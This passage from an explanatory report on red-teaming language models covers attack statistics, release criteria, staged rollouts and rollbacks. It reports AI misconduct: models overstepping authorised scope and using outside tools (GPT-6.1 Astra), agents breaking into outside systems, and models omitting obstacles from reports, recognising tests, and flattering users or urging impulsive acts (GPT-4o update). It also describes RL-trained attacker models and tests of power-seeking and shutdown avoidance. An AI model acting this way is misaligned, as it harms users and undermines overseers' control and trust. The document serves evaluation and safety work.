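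The best-known result, that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew while the other types showed no such trend, held on only one of two measures. The preference model scored the larger RLHF models' worst answers as less harmful, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues had trained the RLHF models to do well on preference-model scores, so the better scores are weak evidence that the larger models were safer, because over-optimisation could also produce them.

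The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, though the researchers thought this was often because those models gave evasive answers. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which was surprising because the same prompting had looked effective on a fixed set of test prompts. Those prompts were probably less challenging than people who could adapt to the answers.

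People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers compared these ratings with the attacker's own. Agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when they counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. Some answers needed an expert to judge them, since a crowdworker can't easily tell whether dangerous-looking chemistry instructions would work.

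The crowdworkers also explored less than the number of attacks suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them earned more per hour by reusing one template with a few words changed. Controlling for the most active people didn't change the main results. But nobody in the crowd attacked the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's staff found a successful type of role-play attack that was missing from the dataset.

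### How many attempts?

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

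An attack success rate can't be interpreted without the number of attempts. For example, a red team might break the old version on 10% of harmful requests with 10 attempts at each, and the new version on 40% with 100 attempts at each. If every request is equally hard, the old version failed in about 1.05% of attempts and the new one in about 0.51%. Each attempt was therefore about half as likely to succeed against the new version, even though its reported success rate is four times as high.

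The team can't work out the result of 100 attempts from the average success rate of single attempts, because requests usually vary in difficulty. If every request had a 1% success rate per attempt, 100 attempts at each would break about 63% of them. If half had a 2% rate and the other half never worked, the average would still be 1%, but 100 attempts at each would break only about 43%. The team should keep the results for each request and report the share it broke after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

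Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. If an automatic judge wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, 100 attempts at each request would produce at least one false success for 39% of requests, even if the model never failed. People should therefore check the answers that the judge marks as successes. They should also check a sample of the supposed failures to see how many real successes the judge missed.

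A red-teaming report should include the time, computing power and money spent and the attackers' level of access, as well as the number of attempts. A specialist who spends an hour on one conversation may find more than a program that sends a thousand similar prompts. The full cost wasn't disclosed for any of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined.

### Training a model to attack

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to write attacks in much the same way as it trains a chat model to write good answers. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a classifier scores the answer for harm. The basic reward for the attacker is

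reward = harm score − β × KL term

where β and the KL term have the same role as in RLHF.

An attacker trained on this reward tends to find a few successful prompts and repeat them. Suppose it starts by writing two attacks equally often, and they score 0.96 and 0.83. With β = 0.02, the best policy writes the higher-scoring attack e^(0.13/0.02), or about 665, times as often as the other. The developer wants to know about both attacks, since the difference in score may reflect only the classifier's confidence.

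One remedy is to add a reward for novelty. The software turns each attack into an embedding and gives a bonus when the attack is far from earlier ones. But if it compares attacks with the average of all earlier ones, the average moves less with each new attack, and the attacker can keep earning the bonus by repeating the same unusual prompt.

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares each attack with the 16 most similar earlier attacks, so repeated attacks soon lose their novelty bonus. The average harm score only has to reach a chosen level. The software raises the weight on harm when the average is below that level and lowers it when the average is above, so once the attacks are harmful enough, the attacker gains more by varying them.

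The table shows their results against a small chat model based on GPT‑2. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| What the attacker's reward includes | Successful attacks | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Harm and distance from all earlier attacks | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Required harm level of 0.9, and distance from the nearest attacks | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
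| The same, with a required level of 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| The same, with a required level of 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Adding any reward for novelty made by far the largest difference to variety of meaning. The new method improved it only slightly more on this measure, although another measure of it rose from 0.076 to 0.110. The success rates are weak evidence about current products because the target model was so small. Zhao and colleagues also attacked two Llama chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The older novelty method succeeded much less often on them, while the new one maintained both its success rate and its variety.

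The attacker can also over-optimise against the classifier. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second classifier they hadn't trained with, the attacker trained only on harm had a much lower success rate. When they trained with a newer safety classifier that covers more subjects, their method found cybersecurity attacks it had missed before. A developer should therefore choose the training classifier with the listed harms in mind and check successful attacks with a different one.

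*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) implements five such methods in the same software to compare them fairly. Small differences in code can change the results of reinforcement learning, which makes figures from separate papers hard to compare. The paper's overall score combines harm with novelty and excludes attacks that a classifier labels as gibberish. None of the five methods scored above 0.5, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Methods that treated readable text as a requirement generally did better.

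A sixth method, which Zheng and colleagues built, beat the earlier ones by a large margin. But its training reward included the novelty measure they used in the overall score, so the comparison favours it. They also used GPT‑2, a model from 2019, as both attacker and target, and their attacks were at most ten tokens long. The benchmark is useful for comparing training methods, but developers can't use it to tell which one would find the most faults in a current chat model.

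Most of this work rewards the attacker for a single message. In *There are Levels to It*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) train the attacker over a whole conversation, so that a harmless early message can be rewarded for helping a later one succeed. They also give the target the full conversation. They argue that withholding it inflates success rates, because the target loses information it could use to defend itself.

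### From successful attacks to failures among users

To get from a red team's success rate to the failure rate among users, the developer also needs to know how often the situation comes up:

failure rate among users = share of conversations with the relevant situation × chance that the model fails in it

Suppose the model fails in 30% of the red team's attempts, and the service handles 10 million conversations a day. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a similar request, the model would fail in 0.003% of conversations, or 300 a day. If only 1 in 10 million does, it would fail about once every three days. The red team's figure is the same in both cases, and even the 30% may not apply to users' requests, because the attackers kept adjusting their prompts until they worked.

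Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate rare failures from a small test. They start with a sample of the requests the model is likely to receive and measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000 would pass almost any ordinary test, but the request's elicitation probability is still 0.01%.

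The researchers then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, which is the statistics of rare maxima, suggests that the share of requests above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. The score that only one request in n exceeds therefore rises in a straight line with ln n. If Q(n) is the corresponding probability, then

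−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The formula predicts another fall of a quarter with every further tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | −ln Q | Predicted highest probability |
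|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A test of 1,000 requests would probably show no failures in this case, but its results are enough to predict that a million requests would likely include at least one that makes the model fail about once in 20 tries.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from the target model's token probabilities without generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the probability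 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make the model look safer than it is.

A model is more likely to give some harmful answer than one particular harmful answer, since the same information can be worded in many ways. The researchers therefore also ran a smaller test, generating 100 to 500 answers to each request and checking them for a keyword. The method still worked fairly well, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

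They also calculated the chance of at least one harmful answer among all the requests:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 independent requests each have a 0.01% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Fixing the few most effective prompts wouldn't remove this risk, because it is spread across many requests.

The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between buying many attacks from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one for the same total cost. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice changed the target's failure probability by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

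The method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. Real attackers learn from refusals and share what works, so their requests can become more effective after release. The study tested Claude models from 2024 and extrapolated to at most a thousand times its sample size, far short of the billions of requests a large service receives. The opposite approach, searching hard for any prompt that causes a failure, can find failures too rare for any user to encounter and can miss common ones if the search is in the wrong place. A developer should do both and keep the two results separate.

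### Using the findings in training

Developers can turn a successful attack into new preference data by having the model write several answers to the attacking prompt and having annotators choose the better ones. At least one answer should be acceptable. Otherwise the labels only show which bad answers are less harmful, a problem described earlier with PKU-SafeRLHF.

*Safe RLHF* trained a model in three rounds. The first round used existing safety prompts, but afterwards the model handled most of these well, so there was little left to learn from them. Before each of the next two rounds, researchers red teamed the current model and added the successful attack prompts to the training set.

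Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe and compared answers separately for helpfulness and harm. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Training then maximised helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. As in *DiveR-CT*, the weight on harm fell when the model met the limit, which weakened the incentive to become safer by refusing everything.

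The share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The test included 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, which the researchers had kept out of training. This shows that the model hadn't simply memorised its training prompts. But these held-out prompts came from the same researchers and sessions as the training prompts, and they had targeted earlier versions of the model, so the result doesn't show how the final model would cope with a new red team.

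To test whether a repair generalizes, the developer should hold out whole types of attack from the training set. If 500 successful attacks come from 10 templates, with 50 variants of each, and the developer holds out a random 10%, the training set will almost certainly contain close relatives of every test prompt. Holding out two entire templates is a much harder test. A new group of attackers should then try to break the repaired model with the same budget as before, because fixed prompts can't adapt to the repair.

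Outside test sets are useful for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues retrained their target model on automatically generated attacks paired with refusals, plus twice as many ordinary instructions. They tested it on three sets of attacks collected by other researchers. The model trained on their more varied attacks resisted these better than the models trained on attacks from the two older methods.

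The model's general knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed, but those tests wouldn't show whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which safety-trained models refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Every set of attacks that a repair addresses therefore needs a matching set of harmless prompts that use similar words. In the medication example, a person might ask how to stop a medicine safely under a doctor's supervision, and the repaired model should still help.

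### Is it a show of diligence?

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety concern comes close to "security theater", which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. All six exercises they studied found harmful behaviour, but none led a company to decide against release. Only three of the six published examples of that behaviour. The companies often didn't explain what they had fixed, and there was no standard for reporting whether the fix had worked.

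Findings from outsiders have also had little visible effect. Feffer and colleagues write that most of the weaknesses researchers reported to developers remained. In one exception, researchers showed how to extract training data from ChatGPT, notified OpenAI, and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after the paper was published.

The critics also think that red teams often look in the wrong places. Of 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private information. The division is debatable, since they put bomb-building instructions in the disputed group on the grounds that such information is already public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that red teaming concentrates on technical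 flaws in models and neglects much of what cybersecurity has learned over decades. It describes red teaming as only a small part of the tools developers need.

Defenders of red teaming can point out that in all six exercises it found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Companies may also reasonably release a model after fixing the problem, so the lack of cancelled releases doesn't prove that they ignored the results. Microsoft's team accepts that some scepticism is healthy and responds with case studies from its own work. The team's emphasis on complete products partly answers the complaint that red teaming focuses too narrowly on models.

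The six exercises are several years old, and companies have since shown they will sometimes stop work over safety. OpenAI did so in August 2026, but after a security incident, so its pause isn't evidence that an ordinary red-team finding would stop a release.

The criticism is strongest when a company reports only that a red team tested its model. Feffer and colleagues want every report to include at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the model underwent. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold working attacks, but that reason doesn't apply to the cost of the exercise or, usually, to a list of the harms nobody tested. If reports also included the number of attempts and the results of a retest, outsiders could judge whether the exercise was serious.

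### Harm without an attacker

Many people harmed by a model are not trying to make it misbehave. Someone who describes a bad business plan may want honest advice and get flattery. Ganguli and colleagues asked their attackers to make the model say offensive and harmful things, so an encouraging answer to a bad plan would probably not have counted as a successful attack.

A developer can ask testers to behave like ordinary users instead. The developer would give them a realistic situation, such as deciding whether to leave a job, without asking them to provoke a bad answer. Specialists would then judge whether the advice could harm someone who followed it. The testers should include people who trust the model's answers, because experienced red-teamers tend to be suspicious of them.

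Jones and colleagues also tested for failures that can occur without an attacker. They had Claude write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the target model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which involved, for example, gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to choose that action under the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real task.

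Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to find. Most conversations in the Anthropic experiment had one to four turns, and *Safe RLHF* and *DiveR-CT* were limited to single exchanges. Even an attacker trained over a whole conversation starts over in the next one.

A lonely person might talk to a chatbot every evening for two months. Each time, the model is kind and says it is always there to listen. A judge who read any one of the 60 conversations would probably approve of it, yet the person may gradually have stopped calling friends. To detect this harm, testers would have to use the same account for weeks with the model's memory switched on, and judges would have to read the conversations as a series and know what was happening in the person's life outside the chat. A test like this takes as long as the harm takes to develop, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

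## Deciding on release and watching a staged rollout

By the time a candidate is ready for release, the developer has audit scores, red-team findings and the opinions of people who have tried it, and these rarely all agree. The developer should decide how to weigh them before seeing the results, as with the rules for halting a training run.

### Writing the criteria in advance

A launch-blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops a release. For each one, the team writes down the prompts, the grader, the version to compare with and the result that counts as a failure. An absolute limit doesn't suit every test. When OpenAI tested GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna for dishonesty, it chose some tasks that were likely to provoke dishonest behavior, so the results don't represent failure rates in typical use, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) explains.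 For such a test, the team can instead require the candidate to do no worse than the version in service.

"No worse" needs a definition. Suppose graders find flattery in 40 of 2,000 replies from the current version and 52 of 2,000 from the candidate. The rate has risen by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.5. A rule that blocks only statistically significant increases would let this candidate pass, and grading fewer replies would make passing even easier. A better rule allows release only if the whole interval lies below a limit, such as a rise of 1 point. This candidate would then fail, though grading more replies could narrow the interval enough for it to pass. A candidate that flatters exactly as often as the current version would need about 3,100 graded replies per version for an 80% chance of passing.

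Testing more criteria requires more replies for each one. If there are ten criteria like this one and the results are independent, an unchanged model would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 6,200 replies per version for each criterion. Developers therefore have to choose which faults can block a release. In early 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to stop a launch.

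The team should also compare the candidate with a fixed older version, as with checkpoints during training. Otherwise, small increases that each pass the rule can add up unnoticed.

One named person should make the release decision and write down the reasons, and that person shouldn't lead the team that trained the model. If someone changes a threshold after seeing the results, the record should show the old and new thresholds and who made the change.

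### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The best-documented release decision that went wrong was to ship an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

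OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the sycophancy further. Memory also made flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company's account describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

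OpenAI had several checks in place before the launch.

| Check | What it showed | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |
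| Safety tests | Nothing that blocked the launch | They mostly covered malicious use, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health |
| A/B test | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | It measured ratings, preferences and usage |

OpenAI's red teams tested frontier models and risky new products for known harms and new risks. The company doesn't say whether the red teams tested this update. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process.

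The company then had to decide whether a few testers' unease was reason enough to withhold an update that had good scores. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to the news site Infobae. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

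### When testers and test scores disagree

The handful of testers were reacting to something the tests didn't measure, which is a reason not to dismiss their judgment just because thousands of users disagreed.

Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault that no test covers, and that testers are uneasy about 60% of those updates and 10% of the harmless ones. If they are uneasy about an update, the chance that it has such a fault is

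(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

or 24%, compared with 5% before anyone tried the model. Good test scores don't reduce this number, because the tests don't cover the fault. A risk of 24% is worth a few days' delay. The testers would object to one update in eight, so a company with five major updates a year would expect less than one such pause a year.

During the pause, the team should turn the testers' unease into something it can measure. The testers save the conversations that felt wrong, both versions answer similar prompts, and graders who don't know which version wrote each answer count a specific behaviour. In April 2025, "slightly off" might have become "praises poor ideas", which graders could have counted within days. If the result is still unclear, the named person decides. But testers' enthusiasm should never override a failed blocking test.

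People often dislike changes to a familiar product, so some objections will be a matter of taste. The percentages in this example are invented. Real ones would be hard to find because companies rarely publish cases where testers were uneasy but the update turned out fine. A developer can keep its own record of objections and check later which were justified.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

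After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations, because it had not announced the April update in advance, expecting the change to be subtle. In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would change its use of feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

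Later documents show progress on measurement and disclosure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared an update with an earlier version on emotional reliance and mental health, but it was published on 27 October, 24 days after the update. In August 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for a ChatGPT update, on the day of release. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for OpenAI's October 2026 models, has sections on deceptive interactions with users and on conversations where users had flagged a problem.

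The company also added checks before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company had begun replaying old conversations, the method described earlier, as part of its safety reviews. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT‑6 Astra and similar models had to go through a blocking alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. It is sensible to evaluate models at that point because an agent can do damage inside the company too.

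None of this proves that a bad result on behaviour would stop a launch. Two decisions from autumn 2026 are better evidence.

### Holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026).

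GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing complex tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two results may be related, since a model trained to push through obstacles may also push through limits the user has set. Jain called the balance between finishing tasks and respecting limits difficult. A release test has to measure both, because an agent could stay within its limits simply by giving up early.

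OpenAI plans to keep the same base model, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI will now withhold a more capable model because of how it behaves, but weaker evidence that it would do so for sycophancy. The company's agents had broken into outside systems that summer, so the danger of an agent exceeding its authority was obvious, but a model that flatters people might still look like a success.

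The threshold is also unclear. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for the later models GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol. They performed about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT‑6.1 Astra. The new fault may have been milder, but outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the standard dropped without the threshold and both scores. GPT‑6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes a pass less convincing.

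### The GPT‑6 Luna update

GPT‑6 Luna had been in the free version of ChatGPT for about three weeks when OpenAI updated it on 29 October 2026 to give shorter, less flattering answers. According to Infobae, which read the system card's addendum, the new version had higher factual-error rates than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still lower than those of GPT‑5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but it gave exact figures for its health tests.

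| Test | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version's MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally precise and the errors were independent, the drop is 2.2 standard errors, which chance could barely explain. But the other four health scores fell too. If the six factual measures were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all six getting worse would be 1 in 64. The measures probably overlap, so the true probability is higher, but a real loss of accuracy is still the most likely explanation.

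Under a simple rule, the update would have failed if the candidate had to be as accurate as the version in service, but passed if it only had to beat the August model.

OpenAI kept its promise to disclose known limitations, but the benefit to users is harder to judge. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update gave no example conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery.

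Before releasing an update that reduces one fault but increases another, a developer should decide how much of an increase it would tolerate. Suppose an update cuts flattering replies from 8% to 4% and raises factual errors from 3% to 3.5%. Out of 1,000 replies, 40 fewer flatter the user and 5 more contain an error. The update is worthwhile only if avoiding eight flattering replies matters more than avoiding one error, and the answer may be different for health questions than for holiday plans.

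### How many replies an A/B test needs

The last test before a full release is usually an A/B test, in which graders check a sample of replies from each group of users without knowing which version wrote them. To compare a fault rate of p₁ in the old version with p₂ in the new one, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

graded replies. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change, at 80%. For a rise from 2% to 3%,

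n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

The table also shows how many replies the test needs if the grader catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of good replies.

| Change in the fault rate | Replies per group, perfect grader | Replies per group, imperfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 7,300 |
| 2% to 2.2% | 80,700 | 163,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 278,000 |

For the rare fault, an imperfect grader increases the required sample almost twelvefold, because about 89% of the replies it flags across the two groups are false alarms. Having people recheck the flagged replies is much more efficient. If they remove all the false alarms, about 29,400 replies per group are enough, and they would have to read only about 330 from each group.

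The formula is valid only if the replies are independent, but replies to the same user tend to be alike. The simplest solution is to grade only one reply per user. A service the size of ChatGPT has plenty of users for this, so the main limit is the cost of grading.

An A/B test like this can detect changes that a forecast misses, such as the rise in emotional reliance described earlier. If grading is accurate, about 92,000 replies per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size while most users are still on the old version.

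### When users like the fault

Comparing users' ratings instead of doing the grading works for faults that annoy people, such as slow or broken replies, but it can make the more flattering model look better.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of honest replies and 80% of flattering ones, and an update raises the share of flattering replies from 5% to 20%. Approval then rises from 61% to 64%. An A/B test with about 4,100 ratings per group has an 80% chance of showing a significant improvement. Because the whole increase comes from flattery, collecting more ratings only strengthens the apparent evidence for the wrong conclusion that the replies got better.

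Tests based on complaints have the same weakness. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI measures factual accuracy on real conversations in which users flagged errors. These conversations are a good source of mistakes that people notice, but users are unlikely to report flattery, such as being told that their business plan is brilliant.

Graders therefore need a more specific question than which reply they prefer. They could check whether the reply points out the plan's main weakness or whether it endorses the user's false claim. The team can also give the model the same plan twice, presented once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's. If the model consistently rates the plan higher when it is presented as the user's, it is flattering users, even if they like its replies.

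### Releasing in stages

In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and increases the share only after a check. This limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, a full release to 500 million weekly users would harm 5,000 people a week, while a release to 1% of them would harm 50.

A plan for a large service might look like this:

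| Who has the new version | Minimum time | Check before the next increase |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and volunteers | 3 days | No tester has an unresolved objection |
| 0.1% of users | 1 day | Crashes, refusals and serious complaints |
| 1% | 4 days | Graded replies for every blocking fault, compared with a random group on the old version |
| 10% | 1 week | The same comparison by language and type of use, and in long conversations |
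| 99% | 3 months | Slow effects, compared with the 1% still on the old version |

The software should choose users at random and keep each person on the same version between stages. If a check is late or a grader breaks, the share of users on the new version should stay the same until someone has seen the results. The team also needs the old version ready to restore at every stage.

Recent rollouts at OpenAI have moved much faster. GPT‑6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* reports that business customers and people on the $100 and $200 Pro plans began to get it a day later, and Plus subscribers a few hours after them. Companies also release in phases for other reasons, such as keeping the service stable, which is how Help Net Security explains the phased rollout of GPT‑6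 Sol and Luna. A few hours may be enough to notice an overloaded server, but they leave little time to grade the model's replies and discuss what to do about them.

Releasing by subscription plan is also a poor test, because people who pay $200 a month probably use the model differently from people on the free plan. The two groups may not get the same model either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that GPT‑6 reached paying users as Sol on 7 October and free users as Luna from the next day. The first day of that rollout therefore couldn't show how Luna would behave with free users.

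Slower stages would not necessarily have stopped the GPT‑4o update, because extra time helps only if someone is grading for the right fault. If approval had been the only check on behaviour, the update could have passed every stage. It might even have taken longer to attract attention, since a release to 1% of users would have produced far fewer public complaints.

### Effects that take months

Users' first reactions to a new version can be misleading. They may enjoy a warmer personality for the first week but tire of it within a month, or gradually come to rely on it. OpenAI said that with the GPT‑4o update it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

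To look for slow effects, a developer can keep a random group of users, called a holdback group, on the old version and compare them with everyone else months later. The comparison has to count people rather than replies. Suppose that after eight weeks, 1% of users on the old version and 1.2% on the new one rely heavily on the chatbot. By the same formula, the developer would need about 42,700 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison should include people who stopped using the service, because if those who disliked the new version leave, the remaining users will look more satisfied than the original group was.

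A large service can easily find enough people, but it will have trouble keeping the versions unchanged for eight weeks. OpenAI replaced the 7 October version of Luna after about three weeks. A developer that updates this often can keep the holdback group on one old version through several updates, but the comparison then measures their combined effect, and someone has to find out which update caused any harm. The holdback group also needs fixes for serious safety faults, so even the old version may change during the comparison.

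## Planning and carrying out a rollback after release

If a fault reaches users, the developer can return the service to an earlier version. This is harder than restoring a checkpoint during training, because millions of people are using the model and businesses have built products on it. Preparation matters most, because the total harm depends largely on how soon someone notices the fault and has the power to act.

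### The cost of delay

Suppose a service produces 100 million replies a day and a new version makes 2% of them faulty, or 2 million a day. The developer takes three days to detect the fault, then moves users back at a steady pace over one day. On average, half of the users are still on the faulty version during that last day, so the total is

2 million × (3 + 1/2) = 7 million faulty replies

Halving the detection time prevents 3 million faulty replies, compared with 0.5 million for halving the reversal time. Each hour spent waiting for a decision adds as many faulty replies as an hour spent detecting the fault. If staff find the fault at 8 p.m. and the only person who can approve a rollback arrives at 8 a.m., the wait adds 1 million faulty replies, as many as the day-long reversal adds.

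Daily grading can reveal a faulty release sooner. Suppose 0.5% of the old version's replies were faulty, 2% of the new version's are, and graders check 1,000 random replies a day. They would expect about 5 faulty replies a day from a version as good as the old one and 20 from the new one. If the team acts whenever graders find 12 or more, it would have a 98% chance of catching the new version on its first day. With a version as good as the old one, it would have a false alarm about twice a year.

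This works only for faults that graders look for, so the developer also needs other ways to hear about problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists reports from employees and users, automated monitoring, and notices from regulators or the press.

### What has to be ready before launch

The developer should save the earlier version's weights, system prompt, filters and settings together. If the team restores only the weights, they may run with the new system prompt, a combination nobody has tested. The team may need to keep the newer filters, though, because they may block attacks discovered after the old version's release. It should therefore test the old weights with the new filters before launch.

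A rollback also requires enough servers to run the old version. Suppose 1,000 servers run the model and the service can spare 50 at a time while they load the old weights. If each batch takes half an hour, the rollback takes 10 hours. If the service can spare 200 at a time, it takes two and a half hours. If the old version needs 25% more computing per reply, the same servers can handle only 80% of the usual traffic, so the developer has to find more servers or limit use.

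Stored memories and tools can also complicate a rollback. The new version may have saved notes about users in a format that the old one can't read, or started tasks with tools that the old one doesn't support. If the old version has a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), it can't continue the longest conversations.

Memories that the old version can read may still pass on the new version's fault. If the new version saved a note that a user's business plan is brilliant, the old version will read that note and may repeat the praise. Earlier replies in a conversation can have the same effect, as when Meta's model copied emojis. The developer should label each memory with the version that wrote it, so that the team can hide or review the suspect ones.

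Rollback triggers need to be in writing, like the rule of 12 faulty replies in 1,000. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend basing triggers on an analysis of possible threats, but also letting people act when no trigger has been met. Their report adapts cybersecurity methods to dangerous faults in deployed models. It focuses on catastrophes, but most of the preparation is the same for a model that gives bad advice.

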